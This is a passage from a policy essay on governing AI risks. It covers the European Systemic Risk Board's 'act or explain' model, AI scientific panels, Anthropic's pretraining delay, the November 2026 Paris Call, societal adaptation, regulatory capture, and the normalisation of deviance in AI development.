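A council can coordinate existing regulators without taking over their work. The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 crisis because no authority was responsible for risks across the whole European financial system. It brings together 78 institutions, including central banks, national supervisors and the Commission. The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a group of its own senior members, describes a procedure with five steps:

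1. Every quarter, officials ask whether the risks have changed since the last assessment.
2. If they find a significant risk to the financial system, the ESRB can issue a warning.
3. If the risk calls for action, it can send a recommendation to a government, a regulator or the Commission.
4. The recipient should act or adequately justify not acting, a rule known as "act or explain".
5. The ESRB grades the response.

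The ESRB can't force anyone to comply with its recommendations. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations*, it decides case by case whether to publish one, since publicity can encourage the recipient to act.

The body decides by majority vote so that no member can block a warning about its own country. If each of the 37 voting members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a warning, only about 15% of warnings would pass under a unanimity rule, but nearly all would pass by majority vote.

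By late 2024 the ESRB had issued four warnings and 30 recommendations on its own initiative. Three of the warnings, in 2016, 2019 and 2021, concerned housing markets in 18 countries. All 18 tightened their policies, mostly by raising banks' capital buffers or limiting what households could borrow. The ESRB later judged the measures sufficient in eight countries and inadequate in ten, and sent recommendations to eight of those ten. Six of the countries warned in 2016 did not receive recommendations until 2019. Such a delay would be too long for a harm that grows quickly, though it may be tolerable for a housing boom.

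Recipients of ESRB recommendations fully or largely complied in 77% of cases and partially complied in 3%. In the other 20%, they took no action, but the ESRB accepted their explanations. It has judged only one jurisdiction non-compliant.

However, the ESRB assigned these grades itself, and the average gives more weight to recommendations with many recipients. If one recommendation went to 90 authorities that all followed it, and nine others went to one authority each and achieved nothing, compliance would be 91% even though nine of the ten recommendations had failed. But the figures leave out cases in which the threat of a recommendation was enough to make an authority act. The ESRB also suggests that some authorities welcome a recommendation because it helps them overcome political obstacles at home.

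The ESRB's limited access to data is a weakness. It gets some detailed data automatically, but to obtain certain data on an individual bank or insurer from the EU's supervisory agencies, it must first explain why that firm matters to the whole system, which it may not be able to do without the data. Its review recommends automatic access.

The ESRB's low publicity is another weakness, because a body without binding powers depends on people noticing what it says. An average issue of its quarterly risk dashboard had 316 recorded views, compared with 7,077 for one edition of the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review*. The count leaves out visitors who refused cookies, but a warning that so few people read probably puts little pressure on a government.

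Denmark's Systemic Risk Council distinguishes between observations, warnings and recommendations. An observation means a risk may be building up and needs close monitoring, but it creates no duty to act. An AI council could use a similar scale. Early payroll data might justify an observation, for example, while a confirmed fall in the number of trainees could trigger a recommendation to raise the training levy.

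### A scientific panel without powers

A scientific panel can study any harm, whichever ministry is responsible for it. Firms also have less reason to lobby a panel that can't give them orders. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which will assess the evidence without prescribing policy.

The EU AI Act gives its scientific panel slightly more influence. Hacker and colleagues explain that the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission then decides whether the model poses a systemic risk in the Act's narrow legal sense. The panel's evidence can therefore inform a decision, but only about a single model. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews made better use of scientific advice on a shared harm.

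| Need | Single AI regulator | Sector regulators with a council | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Clear for models, weak for employers | Broad, if the right regulators belong | Can study any harm |
| Data | Detailed data on models | Detailed data by sector, if members share it | Mostly what others publish or volunteer |
| Independence | One obvious target for lobbying | Members may protect their own sectors | Easier to protect |
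| Tool | Can restrict or block a model | Members' existing powers | None |
| Duty to explain inaction | Only if the law adds one | "Act or explain" | None for those who receive its advice |

A council seems the best of the three designs for most structural risks from AI, because sector regulators already have many of the necessary tools. It would need automatic access to data and strict deadlines for replies, and a scientific panel could supply much of its evidence. A specialist regulator would still be useful for dangerous models. None of the three solves the problem of firms and countries outside its reach.

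### Companies and states in November 2026

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

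The delay probably has much less effect on when AI becomes dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic while changing little for everyone else.

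Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with an only slightly older model. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

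A delay of a few months would help a government that had a law ready, but not one that needed three years to write one. It also would not reduce harm from models that employers already use.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much countries must cooperate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland's approach therefore depends largely on whether China would accept a deal that others could verify.

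Some governments and companies did make a joint commitment that month, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French presidency released on 9 November. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". But the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

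The Paris Call also has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, so a company that ignores it may gain customers from those that follow it.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could include the countries missing from Paris. But a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, even by the standard of the Montreal Protocol.

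### Adapting to the AI that exists

A country can do a lot without waiting for an international agreement. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, taking as given its capabilities and how widely they spread. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt in this way.

Some argue that controlling the models themselves will become harder as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove the safeguards from some models, and restrictions that prevent harmful uses often prevent beneficial ones too.

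Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. A company facing fraudulent AI-written emails, for example, could make its employees' addresses harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plan how to limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

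The same approach could reduce the harm from a shortage of checkers, which in the earlier example led to 200,000 uncaught mistakes a year at $100,000 each. Suppose subsidies for trainees halve the shortage and the number of mistakes, second checks catch half of the remaining mistakes, and faster repairs reduce the cost of each uncaught mistake to $60,000. The yearly cost would then fall from $20 billion to $3 billion, not counting the cost of the measures.

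Bengio and colleagues also recommend building resilience in their 2026 report, because other safeguards will sometimes fail. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats.

Adaptation doesn't remove the collective action problem, so somebody must subsidise the second checks or require them. Adaptation can also be too slow, since training a new checker takes five years while AI companies release new models every few months. And it offers little protection against irreversible harms, or against harms that weaken the institutions meant to adapt, as gradual disempowerment would.

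### Legitimacy, capture and concentrated power

The more power a body has, the more it matters who controls it. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues argue that deciding what counts as a systemic risk under EU digital law involves value judgements and struggles for power, and that vague definitions leave room for political pressure and bargaining by platforms. "Act or explain" partly addresses this objection because elected governments, or the regulators they oversee, still make the decision, although this also means they can decide to do nothing.

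Regulators may also come to serve the industry they supervise, which is known as regulatory capture. AI regulators are particularly prone to this because much of the expertise they need is inside the companies. Even a body that only gathers evidence is exposed. The ESRB warns that financial firms might play down a risk to avoid regulation. Paying evaluators from public funds would help, but they would still need access to the companies' models and staff.

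The opposite danger is a regulator with too much power. An agency that can block any model could protect a favoured company or punish a government's critics. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland still prefers that the government have this power, because companies can't be trusted to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

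Leaving everything to companies concentrates power too. A reasonable compromise is to let one body measure the risk, another act on it, and courts or parliament review what they do. This is slower than giving one agency every power, so emergency orders might need to take effect at once and expire unless a court or parliament renews them.

### Following every procedure and still failing

An organisation with a mandate, data and careful procedures can still become less safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. In the normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a departure from safety standards because it has not yet caused a disaster, and this can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

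Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. The burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the launch was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

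The shuttle programme's 24 successful flights before the *Challenger* disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff had grown used to handling small faults informally, and important information never reached people who could act on it. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the US aviation regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled some of its engineers.

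AI companies face all four pressures, according to Barkett and colleagues. They compete to release models, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and largely write and enforce their own safety frameworks. A company could therefore complete every test its framework requires while gradually accepting more risk.

Public bodies could drift in the same way. Suppose a hospital board requires at least 20 nurses who can work without AI, but each year accepts 5% fewer than the year before because the manager has a good explanation. After five years, the board accepts fewer than 16. Comparing each year's figure with the original 20 would reveal the drift. The same check would help a council that accepts many explanations for inaction.

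The proposed remedies would let safety staff stop a release without needing approval from managers under pressure to ship. Companies would answer safety objections in writing and provide new evidence of safety at each stage of a release. Independent investigators would publish their findings in full, as the NTSB does. Because companies compete, an outside body would probably have to require all of them to adopt these measures.

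Barkett and colleagues admit their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. They chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. AI companies are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were, and may revise their frameworks because they have learned something.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or their standards are drifting. If companies are learning, changes to their frameworks should follow new safety findings. If standards are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face breach looks more like learning. Anthropic's decision in February to make some commitments depend on its rivals looks more like drift, although its later training delay looks more like learning.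 A few decisions aren't enough to show which is happening, but researchers could compare every published revision with the dates of rivals' releases and new safety findings.
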